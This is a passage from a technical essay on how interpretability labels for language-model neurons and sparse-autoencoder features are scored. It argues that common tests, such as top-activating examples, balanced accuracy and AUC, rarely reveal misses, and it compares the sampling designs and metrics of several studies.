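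*Scaling Monosemanticity* collected those grades for roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the fit was worse at weak activations for all four. The researchers chose these four for their straightforward meanings, so the result shows that clean features exist but not how common they are. A separate comparison used the same grades on randomly chosen units and found that SAE features were significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

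### Checking the other direction

To find misses, a researcher has to start from the concept. Bricken and colleagues did this for four features whose concepts they could detect with a formula. The formula for Arabic script scores each token independently of the feature, by comparing how probable a piece of text is in Arabic script with how probable it is in the dataset as a whole.

The feature's 81% precision does not measure how often it misses Arabic script. In a set of random examples, it stayed inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A second feature specific to Arabic script was active there, and a third is active on the first halves of characters that the model splits in two. The dictionary therefore still represented Arabic in these cases, but anyone who monitored only the feature labelled "Arabic script" would have missed them.

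Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the formula's output was 0.74. If activation were a simple yes or no, a phi of 0.74 and a precision of 0.81 would imply a feature recall of about 0.68 (0.74²/0.81). This estimate is rough because the published correlation also depends on the strength of each activation.

The other three features had correlations of 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The base64 correlation may be low mainly because of the formula, not the feature. Bricken and colleagues think their formula is too broad because it also matches hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature.

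Their check on DNA comes closest to a full contingency table, though it shows examples instead of counts. They showed random text at four levels of activation, including zero, and separated the cases the formula accepted from those it rejected. In all but two of the disagreements between feature and formula, the feature fired on real DNA that the formula had rejected, for instance because of a space between triplets. Counts alone would have included these as false activations. The one apparent miss was also real DNA, but the feature began to fire on the next token.

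Bricken and colleagues call their four features "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Even the apostrophe feature described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) doesn't fire on every apostrophe, although most of its activations, especially the stronger ones, are on apostrophes. The label "apostrophes" would therefore have high precision but unknown recall.

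*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured only precision for the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found sensitivity harder to quantify because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. In all six published examples (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), the bridge feature fired strongly and had the highest average activation of any feature.

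This is good evidence that the feature isn't merely matching the English name. It is a weak estimate of recall, since a unit with a recall of only 0.61 would still pass six independent tests about one time in twenty. An encyclopedia's first sentence about the bridge is also about as central an example as one could choose. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes an easy improvement, which is to search a large corpus for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation on each occurrence. That would still leave out references that don't use the name, but it would give an actual count of misses among those that do.

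### What weak activations might mean

Top-activating examples leave out weak activations, which are not always random. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure fires strongly on trains, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which hole to put a part through.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible reasons why precision falls when activations are weak. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature might respond most to central cases and less to related ones. The autoencoder might have failed to separate two features, or features whose directions aren't exactly perpendicular might interfere with each other. Or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at weak activations.

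If weak false activations come from interference, a researcher can reasonably set a threshold and ignore everything below it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives some support for this, since rounding small activations to zero can improve precision without making the autoencoder much worse at reconstructing the model's activations. But if the label is too narrow, a threshold hides the evidence against it. A researcher can't distinguish these explanations from a band's precision, but may be able to by reading the examples in the band. Interference should produce unrelated examples, whereas the bridge feature's weak responses to other bridges and monuments suggest a concept wider than the Golden Gate Bridge.

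For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues also weighted each activation by its strength, and most of the weighted total came from Arabic script. This is a sensible summary of the feature's likely effect on the model, because stronger activations have proportionally larger effects in their one-layer network. It does not measure how often the text is Arabic when the feature fires.

### Does the choice of prompts decide the result?

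In autumn 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published the paper by Tigges and colleagues and Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which both argue that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply published that November, argued that this conclusion depends heavily on the prompts and documents behind it. Interpretability is meant to help people predict how a model will behave in new situations, so explanations that work on familiar text may be of little use.

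The reply proposes further tests on five kinds of text: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, jailbreaks, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as system prompts. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether readers learn more about the model's behaviour from it than from reading the prompt.

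The general point is sound, and both the BERT study and the NetDissect comparison support it. But testingthewaters reports no experiment, so the post gives no evidence that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of the five. The BERT result isn't evidence of this either, because its "neurons" were coordinates of a final sentence summary, while Tigges and colleagues study units inside the MLP blocks of much newer models.

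A neuron can have a single role even if its label changes between datasets. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Top examples from security forums could suggest one label for this neuron and top examples from religious texts another, though its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

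The proposed texts would also fill different cells of the table. Gibberish contains almost no concepts, so it can reveal false activations but hardly any misses. Jailbreaks could reveal both for a unit labelled "requests for dangerous information", because some hide such a request behind harmless wording and others can be rewritten to ask for something innocent.

This advice is in tension with that of Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommend test data that resembles the training data. Ordinary text is better for finding out what a unit usually responds to. Someone who plans to use the unit to detect jailbreaks also needs counts from jailbreaks, and should keep them in a separate table because a few hundred would barely change the totals from a million ordinary prompts.

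## How written labels are scored

After one language model labels a unit, researchers usually have a second model predict where the unit will be active, using only the label. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. An error in the label lowers the score only if it causes a wrong prediction on the test text, so the choice of text largely determines which errors affect the score.

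### Simulating a neuron

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by simulation, in which GPT-4 used the label alone to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations. According to Huang and colleagues, the test used ten passages from the model's training text, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random.

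The five top passages are the ones on which the neuron fires most strongly, so they all fall in the active row of the contingency table. They can reveal a false activation if the neuron fires strongly on something outside the label. In nearly all of the five random passages, the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive, because most concepts and most strong activations are rare. Neither group is likely to include a miss, where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive.

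About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues audited 300 of these neurons with test sets designed to find misses and false activations. For misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. For false activations, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

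These labels were among the best-scoring in the collection, but their average F1 was only 0.56, with a feature recall of 0.64 and a feature precision of 0.50. F1 fell to zero when the researchers paired neurons with labels at random, so the labels did carry information.

These rates come from constructed test sets and could differ on ordinary text. GPT-3.5 probably listed typical examples of each concept, which would tend to raise feature recall. Counting every activation above zero as active probably lowered feature precision, since labels usually fit strong activations better than weak ones.

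The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the scores may still separate good labels from terrible ones. But a researcher who used the scores to choose the most faithful labels within this group would have done no better than chance.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict each label's concept from several neurons at once. F1 was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. The gap was much wider for single neurons (0.60 against 0.29). A small group of neurons can therefore detect a concept fairly well even if nobody would give any of them that label.

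### Why random text rarely contains a miss

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". All five top passages contain "2000", as the label predicts. The label fails only on passages with "2001", where the neuron is inactive. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random passages does is

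1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", only about one test in 2,000 (0.05%) would detect the error. Yet if the two years are equally common, the neuron misses half of the text its label covers.

Adding random passages is an inefficient remedy. The researcher would need about 7,000 for an even chance of including at least one that contains "2001", and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the researcher instead draws passages that fit the label, half of them contain "2001", so five passages give a 97% chance of including at least one.

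The calculation probably makes simulation look slightly worse than it is. Text about the year 2000 often mentions 2001, and the simulator has to predict every token, so a top passage could contain a miss. Top passages can reveal misses this way only when the neglected part of the concept tends to appear near the rest. For example, if a neuron fires only on snakes and its label is "reptiles", its top passages may never mention a tortoise.

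### Telling active text from inactive text

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scores labels with two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Fuzzing can expose a label that gives only the topic. For example, if a unit fires on the word "court" and its label is "legal documents", the judge may recognise the right passages but not the right tokens.

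Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of active and inactive passages, although real units are inactive nearly all the time. The share of active passages that the judge accepts is an estimate of feature precision. The share of inactive passages that it rejects is an estimate of D/(C+D). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and a judge that guesses gets 0.5.

Misses lower only the second share, the fraction of inactive tokens the judge rejects, and joint absences usually far outnumber them there. For the unit in the worked table (A = 900, B = 1,100, C = 100, D = 997,900), a perfect judge would accept 45% of active tokens and reject 99.99% of inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Another 50,000 misses would cut feature recall from 0.90 to below 0.02 but lower balanced accuracy only to 0.70.

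EleutherAI warned that such tests are biased toward feature precision and that random counterexamples are a weak test of feature recall. It expected this problem to get worse as sparse autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses this design, on a language model built so that only a few neurons are active at once. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 random neurons from their top-activating text, then classified 20 new examples for each neuron, ten active and ten inactive. Mean accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with a similar prediction loss. One neuron responds to phrases about loud sounds, such as "loud noise" and "loud bang". Ten ordinary inactive examples are unlikely to mention a scream or a thunderclap, so they would not show whether the neuron responds to those too.

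The active half of the test also tends to raise scores, because *Sparse Transformer* samples active examples in proportion to the strength of their activation. Suppose someone sampled the unit in the worked table this way, using the five activation bands from the discussion of top-activating examples and taking each band's midpoint as its strength. The label would fit about 65% of the sampled activations, although its feature precision is 0.45. If the judge also rejected all the inactive examples, the unit would score 0.83. A label that fits fewer than half of a unit's activations can therefore score above 0.8. The comparison with an ordinary model is still informative, because the same test was used for both models.

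A high score for a label doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic labelling pipeline scored the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models. A random network still turns different text into different activations, so a feature can track a pattern in the text that the network never learned to use.

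### Harder inactive text

One remedy is to choose the inactive passages deliberately. In these tests, a "negative" is any passage on which the unit is inactive. It counts as a miss if the label fits it and as a joint absence if not. A hard negative resembles the text on which the unit fires, so it is much more likely than a random passage to expose a label that is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences chosen for their similarity to activating text are better at proving them wrong.

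In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect of hard negatives. One model labeled features from eight language models, using top-activating examples and examples from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then judged up to 50 new active passages against 50 random inactive ones. In a harder version, the inactive passages activated a different feature with a similar direction. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the judge rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is again chance.

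For 100 randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 9B, AUROC fell from 0.833 with random negatives to 0.675 with hard ones. The average across the eight models fell from 0.79 to 0.68. Delisle and Tan repeated the test with the two models' roles exchanged, with the features that mattered most to each model's predictions, and with a modified type of autoencoder. Scores fell in 63 of the 64 comparisons.

Hard negatives also changed the ranking of the models. With random negatives, the labels for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.833, against 0.753 for the much older GPT-2, but with hard negatives the scores were nearly equal, at 0.675 and 0.677. The Gemma labels were better for telling active passages from unrelated text, but no better for telling them from similar text.

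Some of the fall may come from the judge, because fine distinctions are harder to make even with an accurate label. Scores also depend on which models write and judge the labels. For the 100 features that mattered most to GPT-2's predictions, AUROC against random negatives was 0.470 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral judged them, and 0.665 when Mistral wrote them and Qwen judged. A low score can therefore mean that a unit is hard to describe, that the label is poor, or that the judge applied the label badly.

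De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, report sensitivity and specificity, the two components of balanced accuracy, separately. They trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction, and tested whether this text was a good basis for labels. For each of 512 features, they gave the same label-writing model either 16 of these generated texts or the 16 top-activating passages from a corpus. A judge then read 20 passages that activated the feature, ten that did not activate it at all, and ten that nearly activated it.

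| Basis of the label | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |
| Another feature's label | 7% | 94% | 0.50 |

With the second set of labels, the judge rarely accepted an inactive passage but rejected most of the active ones, which shows that these labels were too narrow. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates, so it would show only that the labels were worse. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the generated texts were too similar to one another and covered only one side of each feature.

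With the corpus labels, the judge accepted only 37% of active passages in the lowest quarter of the activation range. The test took equal numbers from each quarter where possible, so an ordinary sample, with more weak activations, would probably give a precision below 0.71. The judge also wrongly accepted 9% of inactive passages. If the feature nearly fired on all of those wrongly accepted passages, the error rate for near-misses would be 18%, but the published rates combine near-misses with other inactive passages.

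### Writing new text from the label

In generation scoring, a language model writes text to fit the label, and the researcher checks how much of it activates the unit. Each text that does fit is either a hit or a miss, so the share that activates the unit estimates feature recall. The estimate is only as representative as the generated text. For example, EleutherAI notes that for a label about the word "stop", a model might write sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop".

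*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two labels for one feature of Gemma 2 9B by generating a text from each. Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from it, about wrapping a button in an HTML template, did not activate the feature. The paper's own system produced a much narrower label about the Dart programming language and its core library. A text written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's previously recorded maximum of 80.6.

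The broad label, "coding syntax", could easily pass a standard detection test. It fits the feature's top-activating examples, which are Dart code, and a judge would correctly reject most random passages because they contain no code. The errors occur on code in other programming languages, where the label applies but the feature is inactive. A handful of inactive HTML or Python passages would probably have exposed the problem too.

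He and colleagues selected the case as an illustration, with one text for each label, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Their wider comparison suggests that they are common. One of its measures is whether a language model can use a label to write text that triggers the feature. At two layers of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21.0 and 27.8 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels scored 40.0 and 49.4, and SAEExplainer's scored 46.1 and 54.5. He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer on a similar task, which helps to explain its lead. But Claude's labels also scored higher than the default ones for the same features, which suggests that many default labels failed because they were poorly worded.

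During training, the system proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts from each one, and a label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The system is then trained to prefer high-scoring labels to plausible ones that score lower. The paper calls the lower-scoring labels "hard negatives", although they are labels, not passages. Because only the highest activation counts, a label can outscore the others with one text that strongly activates the feature, even if the rest of its texts don't activate it. The score therefore rewards a label for including something that activates the feature, but not for excluding everything that doesn't.

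The table compares the mix of text in each test. Only tests that choose similar inactive text, or start from the label, are likely to contain many misses.

| Test | Text in the test | Cells it mainly samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Bills and colleagues) | 5 top-activating and 5 random passages | A and B at high activation, D |
| Audit (Huang and colleagues) | 20 phrases written to fit the label, plus text that activates the neuron | A, B and C |
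| Detection (*Sparse Transformer*) | 10 active and 10 inactive examples | A and B, weighted toward high activation, and D |
| Detection with random negatives (Delisle and Tan) | Up to 50 active and 50 random inactive passages | A, B and D |
| Detection with hard negatives (Delisle and Tan) | Up to 50 active and 50 similar inactive passages | All four |
| Detection and fuzzing (De Schamphelaere and colleagues) | 20 active passages, 10 with no activation, 10 just below the threshold | All four |
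| Generation (He and colleagues) | Texts written from the label | A and C |

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In recent work on labels, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire argue that short descriptions can predict what individual neurons do. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions, then tested the descriptions in four ways: detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis.

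In the detection test, a judge given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, against random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions are related to the neurons, but how much it shows about misses depends on where the errors are. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 passages out of 10,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both the active and the inactive passages. The judge would accept 95 of the 100 active passages, but also 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones. If those 495 really fit the description, the neuron fires in only 95 of the 590 passages that fit, a feature recall of 16%.

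The same 95% accuracy could correspond to a higher or lower feature recall. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the judge might accept 90% of the active ones and reject all the inactive ones, which would give a feature recall of 100%. Or it might accept all the active passages and reject 90% of the inactive ones, which would give a feature recall of about 9% in the 10,000 passages. Accuracy also depends on the share of active passages in the test. If only one passage in 20 activated the neuron, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be 95% accurate.

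Random text is also the easiest comparison. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with similar text, scores fell substantially. But they tested SAE features with a different measure and much weaker label-writing models, so the size of their drop doesn't carry over to Goodfire's neurons. Random directions would be another useful baseline for the 95% figure, since their top-activating sentences in BERT looked as coherent as those of real neurons.

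Mode classification sorts a neuron's activations into "modes", groups of contexts in which the neuron performs the same computation. Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The sorting can show that an apparent false activation belongs to a second, describable role. But the method starts from text on which the neuron fires, so it can't show how often the neuron stays inactive on text that fits the description.

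The simulation test improves on the 2023 version because a wrong prediction lowers the score more on tokens where the neuron matters more to the model. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones that a judge had predicted from the description, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In text where the neuron is highly active, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

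Scoring a description by how well a judge can predict activations from it gives much better evidence than a set of matching examples, because the judge has to get both the location and the approximate strength of the activations right. The score can also fall when the description leads the judge to predict activity on the wrong tokens of a highly active passage. But a test confined to highly active passages mainly covers hits and false activations, and it includes misses and joint absences only from the surrounding tokens. If the description covers a whole class of text on which the neuron never fires, the test will leave that text out.

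In the input-synthesis test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because the test starts from the description, it could in principle find misses, and it is hard to pass with a badly wrong description. But only one text has to exceed the corpus maximum. A description of "programming" could pass for a Dart neuron if one of the texts happened to be in Dart, even if the neuron stayed inactive on all the others. To estimate feature recall from the same descriptions, a researcher could have the model write ordinary passages that fit them, without trying to maximise activation, and count every passage on which the neuron stays inactive.

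## Which scores and samples reveal a missing cell

A score that barely depends on misses can fail to reveal them even when the test set contains them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the scores. They first showed that evaluations from 19 studies share one structure, which they call NeuronEval. Each evaluation computes a score from two lists, one giving the unit's activation on every input and one recording whether the concept is present there. The evaluations differ in the score, in who or what judges the concept to be present, in what counts as one input (a pixel, a token or a whole image) and in the dataset. By holding the other three fixed, the researchers could compare 18 scores.

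The motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Feature precision | Feature recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Feature precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect feature recall, because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union (IoU).

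### Deliberately wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and changes each "present" to "absent" with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. About half of the hits become false activations. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by marking other inputs as "present" at random until the concept is twice as common. A unit that matched its concept perfectly would then have as many misses as hits.

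A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which it fell by more than 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, both on real units and on simulated units that match their concepts perfectly. The more than 5,000 real units came from image classifiers, a model trained to detect bird attributes, probes for the same attributes, and the output layers of two GPT-2 models. The average results for real units are below.

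| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Feature precision alone | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Feature recall alone | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
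| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the sample top-activating | 88% | 60% | Fail |

The averages make F1 and IoU look slightly better than they are. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, both fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing. A strict activation threshold could explain this. Deleting half the labels halves both the hits and the concept inputs, so their ratio stays the same, and F1 hardly changes if the unit is active on very few inputs. F1 and IoU also had an advantage on hidden neurons, where the correct label is unknown and the researchers used the label with the highest IoU. Correlation needs no activation threshold, and it fell for at least 97% of units in every set.

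Random deletions and additions don't reproduce real mistakes, so the researchers repeated the tests on an image classifier using subcategories and supercategories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The five scores that passed the earlier tests still fell for more than 90% of units.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

To see where the failures come from, suppose a simulated unit fires on all 1,000 concept tokens in a million and on no others, so every score is 1. The next table shows the scores after each change to the labels.

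| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Feature precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feature recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy divide the thousand new misses by roughly a million inactive tokens. Doubling the labels would lower accuracy by a noticeable 0.1 if the concept were present on a tenth of the tokens, but it lowers accuracy by only 0.001 when the concept is present on one token in a thousand. F1 and IoU ignore tokens where both the feature and the concept are absent, so they fall by the same amount however rare the concept is.

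Probes for bird attributes give some confirmation from real units. Each attribute was present in at least 5% of images, and accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC all fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. The same three scores failed on ImageNet classes, each of which makes up only 0.1% of its dataset.

AUC is popular and often looks reassuring. When the unit is used to detect the concept, AUC is the probability that its activation is higher on a random case with the concept than on a random case without it. The precision-recall curve plots feature precision against feature recall as the activation threshold falls, and the area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision across levels of recall.

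For the unit with 900 hits and 1,100 false activations, divided into the five activation bands used earlier, AUC is 0.950 and AUPRC is 0.66. If every band had ten times as many false activations, AUPRC would drop to 0.29, and precision, counting any activation as a detection, would drop from 0.45 to 0.08. AUC would drop only to 0.947, because the extra 9,900 false activations are 1% of the concept-free tokens, so a random concept-free token would still almost certainly be inactive.

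AUC has the opposite weakness when the label predicts the activation, as in Delisle and Tan's detection test and the AUC row of the results above. It is then sensitive to false activations but hardly to misses. AUPRC is much safer for rare concepts in either direction. With the unit as the detector, AUPRC failed the simulated extra-labels test only when the concept was present in about half the data.

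### A good score on a bad sample

Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample and fails when half the sample is top-activating, which is how Bills and colleagues used it in their simulation scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. For a perfect unit, the extra labels can only matter if at least one of them lands among the 25 random inputs. If the concept was originally present on a share γ of inputs, the chance of that is

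1 − (1 − γ)²⁵,

or 93% for a concept on one input in ten, 22% for one in a hundred and 2.5% for one in a thousand. In the simulations, the score fell in 93%, 23% and 2.7% of cases. So the sample accounts for practically the whole failure. This also explains how the GPT-2 labels that Huang and colleagues audited could have excellent simulation scores and a mediocre F1.

A second comparison used units whose function is known, mostly output neurons, each of which predicts a particular class or token. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured whether the correct pairs scored highest. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. The first column averages results over ten sets of units. The second covers a single set whose candidate labels included 400 broader categories as well as 1,000 ImageNet classes.

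| Score | Average of ten sets | Set with broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.884 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.814 | 0.876 |
| Feature recall alone | 0.804 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 0.786 |
| Feature precision alone | 0.672 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, half the sample top-activating | 0.661 | 0.437 |

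On average, feature recall alone does almost as well as F1, although it fails the missing-labels test. It does well because most of the wrong candidates are other classes, and nearly any score can be used to distinguish units for different classes. Feature precision performs far worse once broader categories are added to the candidates, because broadening a label never lowers precision.

Neither of the two tests reveals that cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to every activation. Adding 1 to every activation in the bird model lowered cosine similarity's ranking score from about 0.9 or higher to below 0.05, while correlation stayed the same. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so the constant carries no information about what the unit responds to, and correlation is the better default.

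Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. Hidden units may behave differently from the output neurons that dominate the ranking.

Generated test sets also have a problem that no choice of score solves. Researchers who ask a model to produce examples of a concept often treat everything in an ordinary dataset as concept-free. Some of that text does contain the concept, so the concept labels are incomplete, and correct activations on that text count as false. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating feature recall from generated examples and feature precision from judged activations on real data, as Huang and colleagues did.

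### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Research on image networks had already produced conflicting scores. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared measures of selectivity, meaning how exclusively a unit responds to one class of object. It examined 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

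Under one published criterion, a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same object. Unit 1199 in one of AlexNet's later layers meets this criterion, since 59 of its top 60 images show monarch butterflies. But a threshold that selects only those 60 images includes just 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images, 72 of which don't activate the unit at all.

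| Measure | How it works | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | Share of the 60 strongest activations in one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity | (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is the mean activation on the class and μ₀ the mean on all other images | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value, over all thresholds, of feature recall minus false positive rate | 0.82 |
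| Feature recall at the top-60 threshold | Share of monarchs among the 60 strongest activations | 0.05 |

The second measure compares averages, so it is unaffected by how many images are in each group. A value of 0.92 means the unit's mean activation is 24 times as high on monarchs as on other images. But other images are about 580 times as numerous, so they still supply about 24 times as much of the unit's total activation as monarchs do. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9.

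Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, such as informedness, but informedness can also be high when most detections are false alarms. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one when the unit is treated as the detector, and that version of balanced accuracy failed the missing-labels test. For unit 1199, they report that over 99% of the images above the threshold that maximises informedness are not monarchs. Even a 10% false positive rate would put about 72,000 other images above the threshold, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. Gale and colleagues noticed the problem because they reported the share of false alarms alongside informedness.

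They also measured what percentage of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The highest result for any unit was 8%, again for monarchs. This measure is strict, because a single unusual image from another class can greatly lower the result, and some of those images may show similar butterflies. Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable detector should have a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms.

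Images synthesised to activate a unit as strongly as possible were no better evidence. People consistently recognised an object in these images for 59% of output units but fewer than 5% of the hidden units tested. Even a recognisable image gives no information about the photographs on which the unit stays inactive.

A "selectivity" score can also be calculated without the four cells. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons tied to single diagnostic codes in TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using emergency department records. For each code, they ranked the neurons by how much information they carry about it. They then converted the ranks to a logarithmic scale and defined a neuron's selectivity for a code as that code's share of the neuron's total across all codes. The highest value was 0.73, for congenital malformations, but this does not mean that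 73% of the neuron's activations came from patients with that code. A neuron with a weak link to a code could score highly if other neurons had even weaker links to that code.

### What a clean sample rules out

Every score that passes the two tests requires some knowledge of the inactive row, and misses there can be very hard to find. In the million-token table, 100 of the 998,000 inactive tokens are misses. A random sample of 2,000 inactive tokens contains 0.2 misses on average and has about an 18% chance of containing any.

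Suppose the researcher sees none. The largest miss rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That sounds tiny, but 0.15% of 998,000 tokens is about 1,500 misses. With 900 hits, feature recall could be as low as 900/2,400, or 0.38. Reading 2,000 tokens without finding a single miss therefore fails to show that the unit catches even half of the concept. To bring the limit down to 100 misses, the researcher would have to read about 30,000 inactive tokens and find nothing.

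Typical samples are much smaller. One design that EleutherAI described for detection scoring takes five active examples from each tenth of the activation range and twenty random inactive ones. If the twenty were drawn from the inactive tokens in the million-token table, the chance of including a miss would be 0.2%. Finding no misses among them would still be consistent with as many as about 139,000 misses and a feature recall of 0.006. EleutherAI used the examples to score labels, not to estimate recall, but a reader could easily take a good score as evidence of few misses.

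Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula. For a large random sample of N labelled cases, the variance of an estimate of recall R is

R(1 − R)/(Nε),

where ε is the base rate. To estimate a recall of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03, a researcher needs about 100 cases of the concept. If it occurs on one token in a thousand, that means labelling about 100,000 random tokens. The variance of accuracy has no ε in the denominator, so a modest random sample estimates accuracy well, but accuracy is hardly worth estimating here.

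### Sampling by activation and by concept

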